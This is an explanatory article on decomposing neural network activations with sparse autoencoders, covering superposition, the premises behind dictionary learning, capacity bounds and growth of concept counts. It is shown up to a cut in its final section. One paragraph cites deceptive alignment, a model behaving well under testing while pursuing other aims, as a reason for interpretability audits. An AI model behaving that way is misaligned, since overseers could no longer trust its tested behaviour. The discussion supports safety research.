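# Decomposing neural network activations into a finite set of concepts

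## Activations, directions and the argument in five premises

Sparse decomposition describes the internal state of a neural network as a short sum of parts, each ideally standing for one concept. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks as well as their outputs. The field exists because engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

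The argument for the method is that any dataset, however large, draws on a limited number of meaningful concepts, and any one sentence or picture uses only a few of them. If a network represents each concept as a direction and adds together the directions for the concepts present, researchers should be able to split its activations back into those concepts.

### Activation vectors and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes on a new list. Each list is an activation vector, and d is its length. Language models first cut a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces one activation vector per token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small models, one with a d of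 512 and the other with a d of 1,024. In large models, d reaches several thousand. An activation vector is also a point in a d-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space.

Most language models are transformers, and researchers can read activation vectors from more than one place in a transformer. The main pathway is the residual stream. Each component reads from it and adds its output back, so the residual stream at any depth equals the original token's vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. Some components are multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which apply a simple nonlinear function to each number in a list separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

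The obvious way to read an activation vector is one number at a time. In an MLP block, each number is the activity of one neuron, and it would be convenient if each neuron tracked one property of the input. Some neurons do, and these are called monosemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in image networks that respond to curves.

Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it is strongly active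 for two distinct concepts and altering its activity changes the model's behaviour on both.

There is no reason to expect the individual numbers in the residual stream to mean anything. As Elhage and colleagues explain for word vectors, one could apply an invertible linear transformation to all the vectors and undo it in the weights that follow. This would change what every coordinate means without changing the network's outputs. Doing the same to MLP neurons would generally change the outputs, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which ties the computation to those axes. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

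### Directions that add

If single coordinates are the wrong unit, a natural alternative is a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all d coordinates. Moving along a direction raises some coordinates and lowers others in constant proportions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents concepts as directions and combines them by addition. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

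Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tried the same thing with images. They ran an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball through a vision network and added the two activation vectors. The sum approximated the vector for a single image showing both, and ten further examples confirmed the effect against a baseline. Adding the images' raw pixels did not produce a similar match. By the same logic, subtracting the vector for a ball from the vector for a pink ball leaves a direction for "pink", and adding that direction to the vector for an elephant gives roughly the vector for a pink elephant.

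The hypothesis requires only the last step, from the list of concepts present to the activation vector, to be linear. The concepts themselves can be complicated. For example, whether a text is sarcastic may be an extremely complicated function of its words. Elhage and colleagues argue that this linearity is to be expected because networks consist largely of linear operations. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction. Reading a concept stored in some other way would take several layers. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of all concepts, from a weak version, in which they are the best representation of only some.

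Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector and b is a vector that is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is an atom, a direction of length 1 in activation space (d without an index is the number of dimensions). The number fᵢ(x) is the amount of atom i in this input. The set of atoms is the dictionary. The list of amounts is called the sparse code because almost all of its entries are zero, and K is the number of nonzero entries.

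A small invented case shows the equation at work. Let activation vectors have two coordinates, let b = (1, 1), and let the dictionary hold three atoms:

- d₁ = (1, 0), "is in Arabic script"
- d₂ = (0, 1), "mentions tennis"
- d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), "is a question"

A text that is a question but has neither of the other properties might have the sparse code (0, 0, 5). Its activation vector is then (1, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 5).

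The researcher has to work in the other direction, from (4, 5) to the code, and more than one code fits. The code (0, 0, 5) leads from (1, 1) to (4, 5), but so do (3, 4, 0), (1.5, 2, 2.5) and infinitely many others. A preference for few atoms selects (0, 0, 5). That answer is correct only if texts really do use one atom at a time, since a text in Arabic script about tennis, with amounts 3 and 4, would give the same point. Two dimensions are too few to recover two atoms at once. Hundreds or thousands of dimensions can be enough to recover several, under conditions that the mathematics of compressed sensing makes exact.

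### Superposition

The example has three atoms in two dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, where a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, along directions that are not quite perpendicular. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but if small deviations are allowed, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. A layer with a few thousand dimensions could therefore hold far more than a few thousand concepts.

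The drawback is interference. Suppose someone subtracts b from the vector above and measures each concept by projecting the remainder, (3, 4), onto that concept's direction. The readings are 3 for Arabic script, 4 for tennis and 5 for question. The first two are false and arise only because d₃ overlaps with both of the other atoms. In a network with many dimensions, the atoms overlap much less and the false readings are smaller. False readings also occur only when a concept is active to cause them, so interference does less harm the rarer each concept is.

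Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They invented five features of unequal importance, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained a network to compress the five values into two numbers and then reconstruct all five, with a ReLU at the end to filter out noise. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stored only the most important features, one per dimension, however sparse the data was.

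Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. If a layer holds many more directions than neurons, most directions must involve many neurons, and each neuron must contribute to many concepts. But superposition is not the only possible explanation. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron that helps to predict the next token. There are four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

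### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

The worked example came with a dictionary, but in a real network nobody knows the atoms. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. Classic autoencoders make that layer narrow to compress the data. An SAE usually makes it wider than the input and forces most of its units to be zero for any given input. Each unit in this layer is called a latent.

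An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes the amounts:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Wₑ is a matrix with one row per latent, and bₑ holds an adjustable offset for each latent, which can suppress weak readings such as those from interference. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, which is the equation above. The decoder's columns, dᵢ, are the learned atoms. The researcher picks the size of the learned dictionary, m, in advance.

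Training adjusts all these numbers by gradient descent, that is, by many small steps that each reduce a score. The standard score for one activation vector is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the amounts multiplied by the constant λ, which sets the penalty's weight. In the invented example, the amounts add up to 5 for the code (0, 0, 5), 7 for (3, 4, 0) and 6 for the three-way mixture, so the penalty favours the code with one atom. The L1 penalty is used instead of a count of the active latents because the count, though closer to the aim, stays constant under small changes and then jumps, which gives gradient descent no useful gradient. The atoms also have to keep length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every amount and doubling every atom, without making the code any sparser.

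The L1 penalty also lowers the amounts of concepts that are plainly present, a side effect researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 1, the best amount of d₃ in the example is 4.5 rather than 5, because the lower amount adds only 0.25 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.5 off the penalty. A top-K rule avoids this problem by keeping the encoder's K largest readings and setting the others to zero, with no penalty on size. Applied to the readings 3, 4 and 5 with K = 1, it returns (0, 0, 5). Barez and colleagues describe several other designs, including one that learns a separate threshold for each latent and one that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs, so that complicated inputs can use more than simple ones.

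Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Some latents stopped responding to anything during training, and the researchers periodically reset them to match vectors that the SAE reconstructed poorly. They had first tried several older dictionary-learning algorithms, which search for the best code for each vector separately. They preferred the SAE partly because it can handle far more data. They also worried that a more powerful search might find structure in the activations that the network cannot use, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers.

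A trained SAE provides a direction for each latent and a record of which inputs activate it, but no labels, so someone has to work out what those inputs have in common. Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure for this. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

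### From image patches to language models

The idea predates its use on language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have a sparse structure, meaning that a few descriptors from a large set can represent any one image. They cut photographs of natural scenes into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and used an algorithm to learn 192 basic patterns by minimizing reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity across many patterns. The learned patterns were mostly short edges at particular positions, angles and scales, similar to those that cells in the mammalian primary visual cortex respond to. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied the case with more patterns than input dimensions. Arora, Li and colleagues applied the method to words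 in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). They argued that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match, the act of fastening), with each sense weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. Using sparse coding, they found about 2,000 "atoms of discourse" shared across the vocabulary, which connect the garment sense of "tie" to "shoe" and "jacket". Klindt and colleagues trace related work on word vectors back to 1989. They describe a 2012 study in which a sparse version of such vectors raised precision on an interpretability test from 46% to 92%.

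Two groups applied SAEs to language model activations in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues reported in September that their SAE latents scored higher on automated interpretability than neurons, random directions or the output of standard statistical decompositions, although the advantage faded in later layers. Bricken and colleagues published a detailed study of 4,096 latents from a one-layer transformer in October. Researchers have since extracted millions of latents from large models, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool while presenting a new variant. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, and used neurons directly to trace how a model arrives at its outputs.

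### The five premises

By design, an SAE can only return a sparse sum, whatever activation vectors it receives. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) therefore warns that the results of dictionary learning reflect the assumptions built into the tool as well as the network under study. Those assumptions are listed below, where N is the number of items in the data and M is the supposed true number of concepts.

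1. Finiteness: a finite list of M concepts covers the data, so that every one of the N items is describable by which concepts on the list it has and how strongly.
2. Sparsity: each item uses at most K of the M concepts, and K is much smaller than M.
3. Linearity: the network gives each concept one fixed direction, and an item's activation vector is the sum of the directions of its concepts, each multiplied by its amount.
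4. Recoverability: the N activation vectors, without any labels, are enough to find the M directions, apart from their order and scale.
5. Meaningfulness: each direction found in this way stands for a property of the data that a person could describe.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) combines the first three premises into one mathematical postulate. The postulate is that the network's vector for every possible input is exactly a sum of at most K atoms from a fixed dictionary of M, each multiplied by a positive amount. A further condition on the atoms guarantees that these amounts can be read from the sum. One of the paper's examples is a headline about Novak Djokovic overwhelming Rafael Nadal to win the Wimbledon title. Its vector should reveal that the text is about tennis and mentions each player, and that the match was a final, took place in England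 and ended in a decisive victory. The full list of concepts might be enormous, but this headline needs only a few of them.

These assumptions also appear separately in other papers. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) gives the intuition behind premises 1 and 2, that all the text on the internet may span a great many concepts while a single sentence often contains very few. According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), most mainstream SAEs assume the relation between concepts and activations is linear and deterministic, so the same concepts in the same amounts always produce the same vector. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers typically assume premise 5, that each component of the underlying code is a concept humans can interpret.

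The premises concern different things, and one can fail while others hold. Finiteness and sparsity are claims about the data. Linearity is a claim about the network, which might handle sparse data perfectly well and still store some concepts in a form other than a single direction. Recoverability depends on the method and the sample as well: the directions could exist and the available data still be compatible with several different dictionaries. Meaningfulness brings in the people who read the results. An SAE could recover every direction exactly and some of them could still match nothing that anyone has a word for. (A bolder claim, the strong feature hypothesis, holds that such features account for everything a network represents and does.)

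### What a complete catalogue would offer

If all five premises held for a layer, a catalogue of M entries would cover everything that layer represents. Each entry would have a direction and a description in plain words. For any input, a short list of at most K entries and their amounts would account for the whole activation vector.

Decomposing activations into concepts would reduce how much a person has to interpret. Bricken and colleagues point out that the volume of activation space grows exponentially with its dimension, so nobody could search or enumerate it without first breaking it into parts that can be understood separately. If any 10 of 1,000 concepts can occur together, there are more than 10²³ possible combinations, but someone who understood the 1,000 concepts could interpret any combination.

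Safety researchers could use such a catalogue to look for deception that behavioural tests might miss. Developers now judge a model mainly by its behaviour, and Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural methods are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training and testing while pursuing other aims. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the risk that future systems will deceive people as a reason to reverse-engineer them. According to Bricken and colleagues, even a good partial decomposition would let researchers monitor a network for a specific feature, change its behaviour predictably by altering a feature's amount, and show that the network used a given property of the input to reach its output. An auditor with a partial catalogue might discover that a layer represents an intention to deceive, but would need the complete catalogue to conclude that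 it does not.

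## What it means for a dataset to need finitely many concepts

The finiteness premise holds that a list of M concepts covers the data. Whether anyone could complete such a list depends on what "finite" means, because the word can stand for four different claims:

- A dataset of N items never needs more than N atoms, since each item can have an atom to itself.
- A layer of fixed width and fixed numerical precision can hold only finitely many distinguishable directions.
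- One fixed list of M concepts, with M far below N, suffices however much data anyone adds.
- The number of concepts needed keeps growing with the data, but slowly.

To say that a dataset needs finitely many concepts is to say that a fixed list of concepts remains sufficient as the dataset grows. A weaker claim is that the number of concepts grows slowly with the dataset, but then any catalogue eventually misses some. One atom per item is always enough, and a layer's capacity is finite, but neither fact makes a catalogue of concepts possible.

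### One atom per data point

Any N activation vectors can be described exactly with K = 1 if the dictionary contains the N vectors themselves, scaled to length 1, and each item uses only its own atom. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) mentions the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent at a time and whose latents are spread densely through activation space. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly, and the paper calls it "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

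Such a dictionary records items without relating them to one another. Jorge Luis Borges's short story "Funes the Memorious" describes a man with this kind of mind, who remembers everything he perceives but cannot generalize. Funes invents a numbering system in which every number has its own name, such as "the Whale", and cannot see why this defeats the purpose of a number system. His system needs 100,000 names for the numbers from 0 to 99,999. Ordinary notation needs only 50 atoms, one for each of the ten digits in each of five places, and each number uses five of them.

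A smaller example shows that a larger dictionary can allow a smaller K. Suppose each picture in a dataset shows a single circle, triangle or square in red, green or blue. Six atoms, one per colour and one per shape, describe all nine kinds of picture with K = 2. Nine atoms, one per kind of picture, describe them with K = 1. Both dictionaries are finite and exact, but they handle new kinds of picture differently. If the dataset contained no green squares, the six-atom dictionary could still describe one that appeared later. A dictionary with one atom per kind of picture would have only eight atoms, and none of them would match a green square.

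An SAE may not learn the six atoms. Suppose the atoms for "red" and "circle" are perpendicular, have length 1, and are each used in an amount of 1. The amounts add up to 2, whereas a single "red circle" atom of length 1 reaches the same point with an amount of √2, or about 1.41. An SAE with spare latents can therefore lower its L1 penalty by using separate latents for combinations.

The number of atoms can also differ from the number of concepts. If the constant vector b is the vector for a red circle, four atoms are enough: "green instead of red", "blue instead of red", "triangle instead of circle" and "square instead of circle". Each of the nine kinds of picture needs at most two of these atoms, yet none of them stands for "red".

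The trade-off becomes much steeper as the number of attributes grows. Suppose each item has 20 attributes, each with ten possible values. An atom could stand for one value of one attribute or for a combination of values from several attributes.

| Attributes covered by each atom | Atoms in the dictionary | Atoms used per item (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 5 |
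| 10 | 20 billion | 2 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 1 |

At the other extreme, a small dictionary can describe any activation vector if K is large enough. The d coordinate axes, each taken in both directions, form a dictionary of 2d atoms that describes every activation vector exactly, using up to d atoms at a time. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as K approaches d. A finite M therefore means little unless K is also small. One way to choose between dictionaries is minimum description length, which favours the dictionary whose atoms and codes together take the fewest bits to write down.

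Sometimes a larger dictionary cannot reduce the number of atoms needed per vector. Peng and colleagues proved this for vectors that can each be described exactly using at most K atoms from a dictionary of M well-behaved atoms. They also assumed that any K of the atoms can occur together and that their amounts vary freely. Then no well-behaved dictionary of any finite size can describe all the vectors exactly using fewer than K atoms per vector, and any dictionary with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K of them for some inputs.

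The coloured shapes fall outside this theorem only because each concept's strength is fixed. If the strengths of "red" and "circle" varied independently, the vectors for red circles would fill part of a plane. A single atom covers only a line, so no finite number of atoms used one at a time could describe them all.

Peng and colleagues also informally describe someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". That one word is enough until the person sees a tree without a sidewalk and has to call it a "nosidewalk" "sidewalktree". With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", the vocabulary would be no larger and the description of the lone tree would be shorter. This is a reason to expect reusable parts to prevail over memorized combinations, provided the data contain the parts in enough different combinations.

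### How many directions fit in a layer

The capacity claim is about the network and would hold even if the data contained no concepts. It depends on limited precision, because even one coordinate with unlimited precision could in principle distinguish infinitely many messages. In the realistic case, where each coordinate lies between −R and R and two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, a layer with d dimensions has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ distinguishable vectors (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). With d = 4,096, R = 10 and δ = 0.1, that is about 10⁹⁴³⁴, which is finite but far too large to rule anything out.

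It is more useful to count how many nearly perpendicular directions can fit, because these interfere little with one another. Here, nearly perpendicular means that the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its atoms, stays below a small number ε. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short derivation using random vectors.

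Build M vectors by tossing a coin for every coordinate and setting it to 1/√d or −1/√d. Each vector then has length 1. The cosine between two of them is the average of d numbers, each of which is +1 or −1 at random, so its typical size is 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray from zero, gives

Pr(|cosine| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

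for any one pair. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair exceeds ε is less than M² exp(−dε²/2). This is at most 1 if

M ≤ exp(dε²/4).

For any such M, some sequence of coin tosses must therefore produce M vectors whose pairwise cosines all stay within ε.

With d = 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions at ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at ε = 0.2. Because d is in the exponent, doubling it squares the count, so a layer with 8,192 dimensions has room for about 780 million directions at ε = 0.1. The formula is a guarantee about random vectors and can fall well below the true maximum. For d = 512 and ε = 0.1, it gives fewer than four directions, although 512 exactly perpendicular ones fit.

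Garg and colleagues use a theorem by Noga Alon which implies that, for a fixed small ε, the number of directions can grow at most exponentially with d. The coherence also has a lower limit above zero when there are more atoms than dimensions. According to the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, 8,192 atoms in 4,096 dimensions must include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.011.

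### How many concepts can be read out

Fitting directions into a layer is only part of the problem, since a catalogue is useful only if someone can tell from a sum which directions went into it. Shi and colleagues, who list seven quantities that researchers call capacity, give an example in which the directions fit but can't always be recovered. Three directions in a plane are as far apart as possible when they are at 120° to one another. If all three are active in equal amounts, they sum to zero, just as when none is active, so no method can distinguish the two cases from the sum.

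A linear probe reads a concept by projecting the activation vector onto one fixed direction, and each other active atom adds an error proportional to its cosine with that direction. If no amount exceeds 1 and K atoms are active, the total error is at most K times the coherence. Garg and colleagues use this bound to show that on the order of K² log M dimensions are enough to read every combination of K concepts to a fixed accuracy.

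Suppose the list has 100,000 concepts, 20 are active at once, and the readings must be correct to within 0.5 so that an amount of 1 can be told apart from 0. The coherence then has to be 0.5/20 = 0.025, and the formula for random vectors gives about 74,000 dimensions, many more than the few thousand in the layers described so far.

Better probes would not help much. Garg and colleagues proved that any set of linear probes needs at least on the order of (K²/log K) log(M/K) dimensions, even if the direction for reading a concept differs from the direction that represents it. The result is about the same if each probe adds an offset and a nonlinear function such as ReLU, as an SAE's encoder does. Methods that search for the sparsest code can work with on the order of K log(M/K) dimensions, but they require more computation.

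These results require one dictionary to work for every possible combination of K concepts, including combinations in which all the interference happens to push in the same direction. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks for less. For any given combination, the readings only have to be accurate with high probability when the atoms point in random directions. The contributions from different atoms then have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum typically grows with √K instead of K. Without noise, the sufficient number of dimensions is

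d ≥ (2K/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

where ε is now the permitted error in a reading and δ the permitted probability of failure. For the same 100,000 concepts, with K = 20, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is about 2,700 dimensions instead of 74,000.

Under the same formula, the number of atoms allowed falls steeply as K rises. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and the same ε and δ, it is about 9 × 10¹⁹ when ten atoms are active at once, 660 million when 20 are active and 1,800 when 40 are active. Vompa checked the theory in simulations with up to 4,096 atoms and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. A refined version of the estimate closely matched the observed failure rates where failures were rare. However, the simulations also used random atoms. A trained network may give related concepts, such as "Christmas" and "December", similar directions, which can make familiar combinations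 easier to read and unusual ones harder.

Capacity also depends on details of the layer that reads the concepts. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) likewise derives a capacity that is exponential in d/K, for layers that either recover concepts or detect when several of them are present together. When a layer detects such conjunctions, one choice of offset reduces its capacity to the fourth root, for example from 100 million concepts to 100.

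Limits on computation are tighter than limits on storage, so a layer may have room for a concept that the network cannot compute from its input. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks including logical operations on pairs of features, a network of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. If the unspecified constant were 1, that would be about 2 million features for 4,096 neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) instead constructed networks of width d that emulate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that is about 262,000 for d = 4,096.

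Whichever bound applies, a layer's finite capacity does not imply that the data need only finitely many concepts. If the data needed more concepts than the layer could hold, training would drop the less important ones, as it did in the toy models of superposition, and the layer would still contain a finite number. A complete catalogue of the layer's concepts would then omit some that the data need.

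### A fixed list for any amount of data

The premise is that one finite dictionary describes every dataset of the relevant kind, including data that nobody has collected yet. This is stronger than the trivial claim that each dataset can be described by some finite dictionary, which could differ from one dataset to the next. Peng and colleagues' postulate makes the stronger claim, since M and K are the same for every possible input.

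If a fixed list of concepts suffices, a dictionary learned from enough data should describe new items as accurately as old ones, with no more atoms per item. Researchers can test this prediction. A dictionary with one atom per data point fails the test because it has no atom for item N + 1.

Other theoretical work often starts from a similar assumption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of data points, such as all the pictures of tigers, and assumes that finitely many of these sets cover the data, even if the data is infinite. For a finite dataset this is automatically true, but it puts almost no limit on the number of concepts. A dataset of 100 items has about 10³⁰ subsets, and each counts as a concept under this definition, so the assumption is interesting only if far fewer concepts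 are enough.

A fixed list could still be enough for unlimited data, because its concepts combine. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 concepts from a list of 10,000. Adding one more concept to the list creates another 8 × 10⁵⁸ combinations, whereas adding one atom to a dictionary with K = 1 allows only one more kind of item. The amount of each concept can also vary continuously, so each combination covers a range of activation vectors, and a text has a separate activation vector for every token. Most of the combinations will never occur, and many would make no sense. But there are so many that running out of them is no reason to expect the list to keep growing.

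The same arithmetic explains how 10,000 atoms could be enough even though people can name far more than 10,000 things. "Red circle" does not need its own atom if "red" and "circle" have them. Zhang and colleagues count how many concepts a set of units can label if each concept may correspond to a combination of units. With 10,000 latents and at most two per concept, the limit is about 50 million. This counts only the available labels and, as they point out, does not guarantee that different combinations pick out different inputs. Still, because concepts can be combined, M should count only those from which the rest can be built, and people may disagree about which those are.

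M also depends on the data. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a dataset of Stack Overflow programming questions probably involves fewer concepts than a dataset of all the papers on a large research archive, and that a single question involves fewer than a single paper. It suggests vocabulary size as a rough guide to the number of concepts in language. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has about 273,000 headwords, while Esperanto, a language designed to be easy to learn, has about 16,000 words.

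The gap between those two figures partly reflects the tradeoff between dictionary size and K again. Esperanto builds many words from a small stock of parts. For example, one of its words for "hospital", *malsanulejo*, combines parts meaning "opposite", "healthy", "person" and "place". A vocabulary therefore gives only a rough idea of M, even for a single language. All this also assumes that a concept takes up a fixed number of directions, which is less obvious for graded concepts such as dates or colours.

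### A list that keeps growing

Perhaps no fixed list of concepts is enough, and new data always bring some new ones. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2005) introduced a standard statistical model for this situation, the Indian buffet process, in *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*. It describes a table with one row per item and one column per feature, and each entry shows whether the item has the feature. They started with a fixed number of columns and let that number go to infinity. Their review, *The Indian Buffet Process* (2011), describes the table as having a finite number of rows and an unbounded number of columns.

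The name comes from a restaurant with an endless row of dishes, where customers stand for items and dishes for features. *A non-parametric conditional factor regression model for high-dimensional input and response* (2013) gives the rule for choosing dishes. For each dish k that earlier customers have tried, customer i takes it with probability mₖ/i, where mₖ is the number of earlier customers who took it. The customer then tries some new dishes, whose number is drawn from a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent rare events) with mean α/i.

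Popular dishes thus become more popular, and later customers take fewer new ones on average. The first customer takes α dishes on average. If the first i − 1 customers have taken α each, their choices add up to α(i − 1), so customer i takes on average α(i − 1)/i old dishes and α/i new ones, which again add up to α. Every item therefore has α features on average, however long the process runs.

The expected number of different features in N items is the sum of the new ones:

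α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ α(ln N + 0.577)

With α = 20, the total is about 288 features for a million items and 426 for a billion. Each tenfold increase in the data adds about 46 features. The total never stops growing, but any finite dataset uses only finitely many features, and a catalogue made from the first million items would contain two thirds of the features needed for a billion.

The figure of 288 is too low to be a realistic estimate for language. It would mean that the average feature occurs in about 7% of all items, which cannot be true of concepts as specific as a particular tennis player. It is this low because a single parameter, α, controls both the number of features per item and the total number of features. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich describe a version with a second parameter, which lets the two vary independently.

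The model also has no strict maximum K. *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (2015) points out that the standard process and several of its relatives force the number of features per item to follow a Poisson distribution. If that distribution had a mean of 20, about 25,000 items in a billion would have more than 40 features, so sparsity would hold for nearly all items. The paper offers a variant that allows any distribution.

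Growth can also be much faster than logarithmic. Under Heaps' law, an empirical rule about vocabulary, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, often with an exponent of around a half for English. If a text of n words contains 40√n different words, a million-word text has a vocabulary of 40,000 and a billion-word text has one of about 1.3 million. That is an increase by a factor of more than 30, compared with 1.5 for the buffet process over the same range.

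If the number of concepts grew like this, a catalogue from a small sample would contain only a small part of what a large sample needs. But words are an imperfect guide here too, because many of the new words in a long text are names, numbers and misspellings that existing concepts may be enough to describe. For example, a surname that hasn't occurred before can still be described as a surname, and perhaps as a Polish one.

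Which of these patterns applies to concepts depends on the data, but a researcher can prejudge it by choosing a model. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (2022) reports that the expected number of features grows logarithmically or polynomially under the standard process and its two- and three-parameter versions, so they can produce many unnecessary features when the true number is finite. The paper proposes a variant in which the distribution of the number of features converges as the data grow. Choosing between the original process and this variant therefore means assuming whether the list of concepts keeps growing.

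It is hard to tell a fixed list of concepts from a growing one by counting, because the counts can look exactly the same. Peng and colleagues expect the frequencies of concepts to follow a power law, with a few common concepts and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose there are exactly a million concepts and the concept at rank r occurs in one item in r², so that the most common occurs in every item, the second in one in four, and the third in one in nine. If concepts occur independently, a million items will contain about 1,800 different concepts and a billion items about 55,000. The count rises roughly with the square root of the number of items, as in the vocabulary example. It begins to level off only at around a trillion items, when about 910,000 of the concepts have appeared, so someone with a billion items couldn't tell from the count that the list was finite.

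The difference may not matter much for describing typical data. In the buffet process with α = 20, about one item in 50,000 has a new feature after a million items, and one in 50 million after a billion. Even in the vocabulary example, only one word in 50 is new after a million words, and one in 1,600 after a billion. A catalogue that stopped growing would still cover nearly everything in an average text. But the missing concepts would be those that seldom or never occur in the data used to build it, and a dangerous concept could easily be among them.

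## How sparse use makes the decomposition solvable

When a dictionary has more atoms than the layer has dimensions, an activation vector has infinitely many codes, as in the earlier example with three atoms in two dimensions. Limiting the number of active atoms can leave only one possible code. Under stricter conditions, the limit also determines the dictionary, so researchers could in principle recover both the atoms and the codes from the activation vectors alone.

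### Why few atoms can mean one code

Take a layer with four dimensions and a dictionary of five atoms, and ignore the constant vector b. Four of the atoms are the coordinate axes, and the fifth is d₅ = (½, ½, ½, ½). One code for the vector (4, 2, 2, 2) uses 4, 2, 2 and 2 units of the axes. But each unit of d₅ can replace half a unit of every axis, so for any number t, the code

(4 − t/2, 2 − t/2, 2 − t/2, 2 − t/2, t)

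gives the same vector. For almost every t, all five atoms are active. At t = 0 and t = 8, four are active. Only at t = 4 does the number fall to two, with the code (2, 0, 0, 0, 4). Anyone who knows that at most two atoms are active therefore knows the code.

This works for every vector that two of these atoms can produce. If two different codes with at most K atoms each gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K atoms that adds up to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2K atoms is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call this guarantee of a unique code the spark condition. It requires at least 2K dimensions. In the example, any four of the five atoms are independent, so codes with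 two atoms are unique.

A sixth atom, d₆ = (½, ½, −½, −½), would break the guarantee. The sum of d₅ and d₆ is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is also the sum of the first two axes, so this vector has two codes with two atoms each.

### Coherence and its worst case

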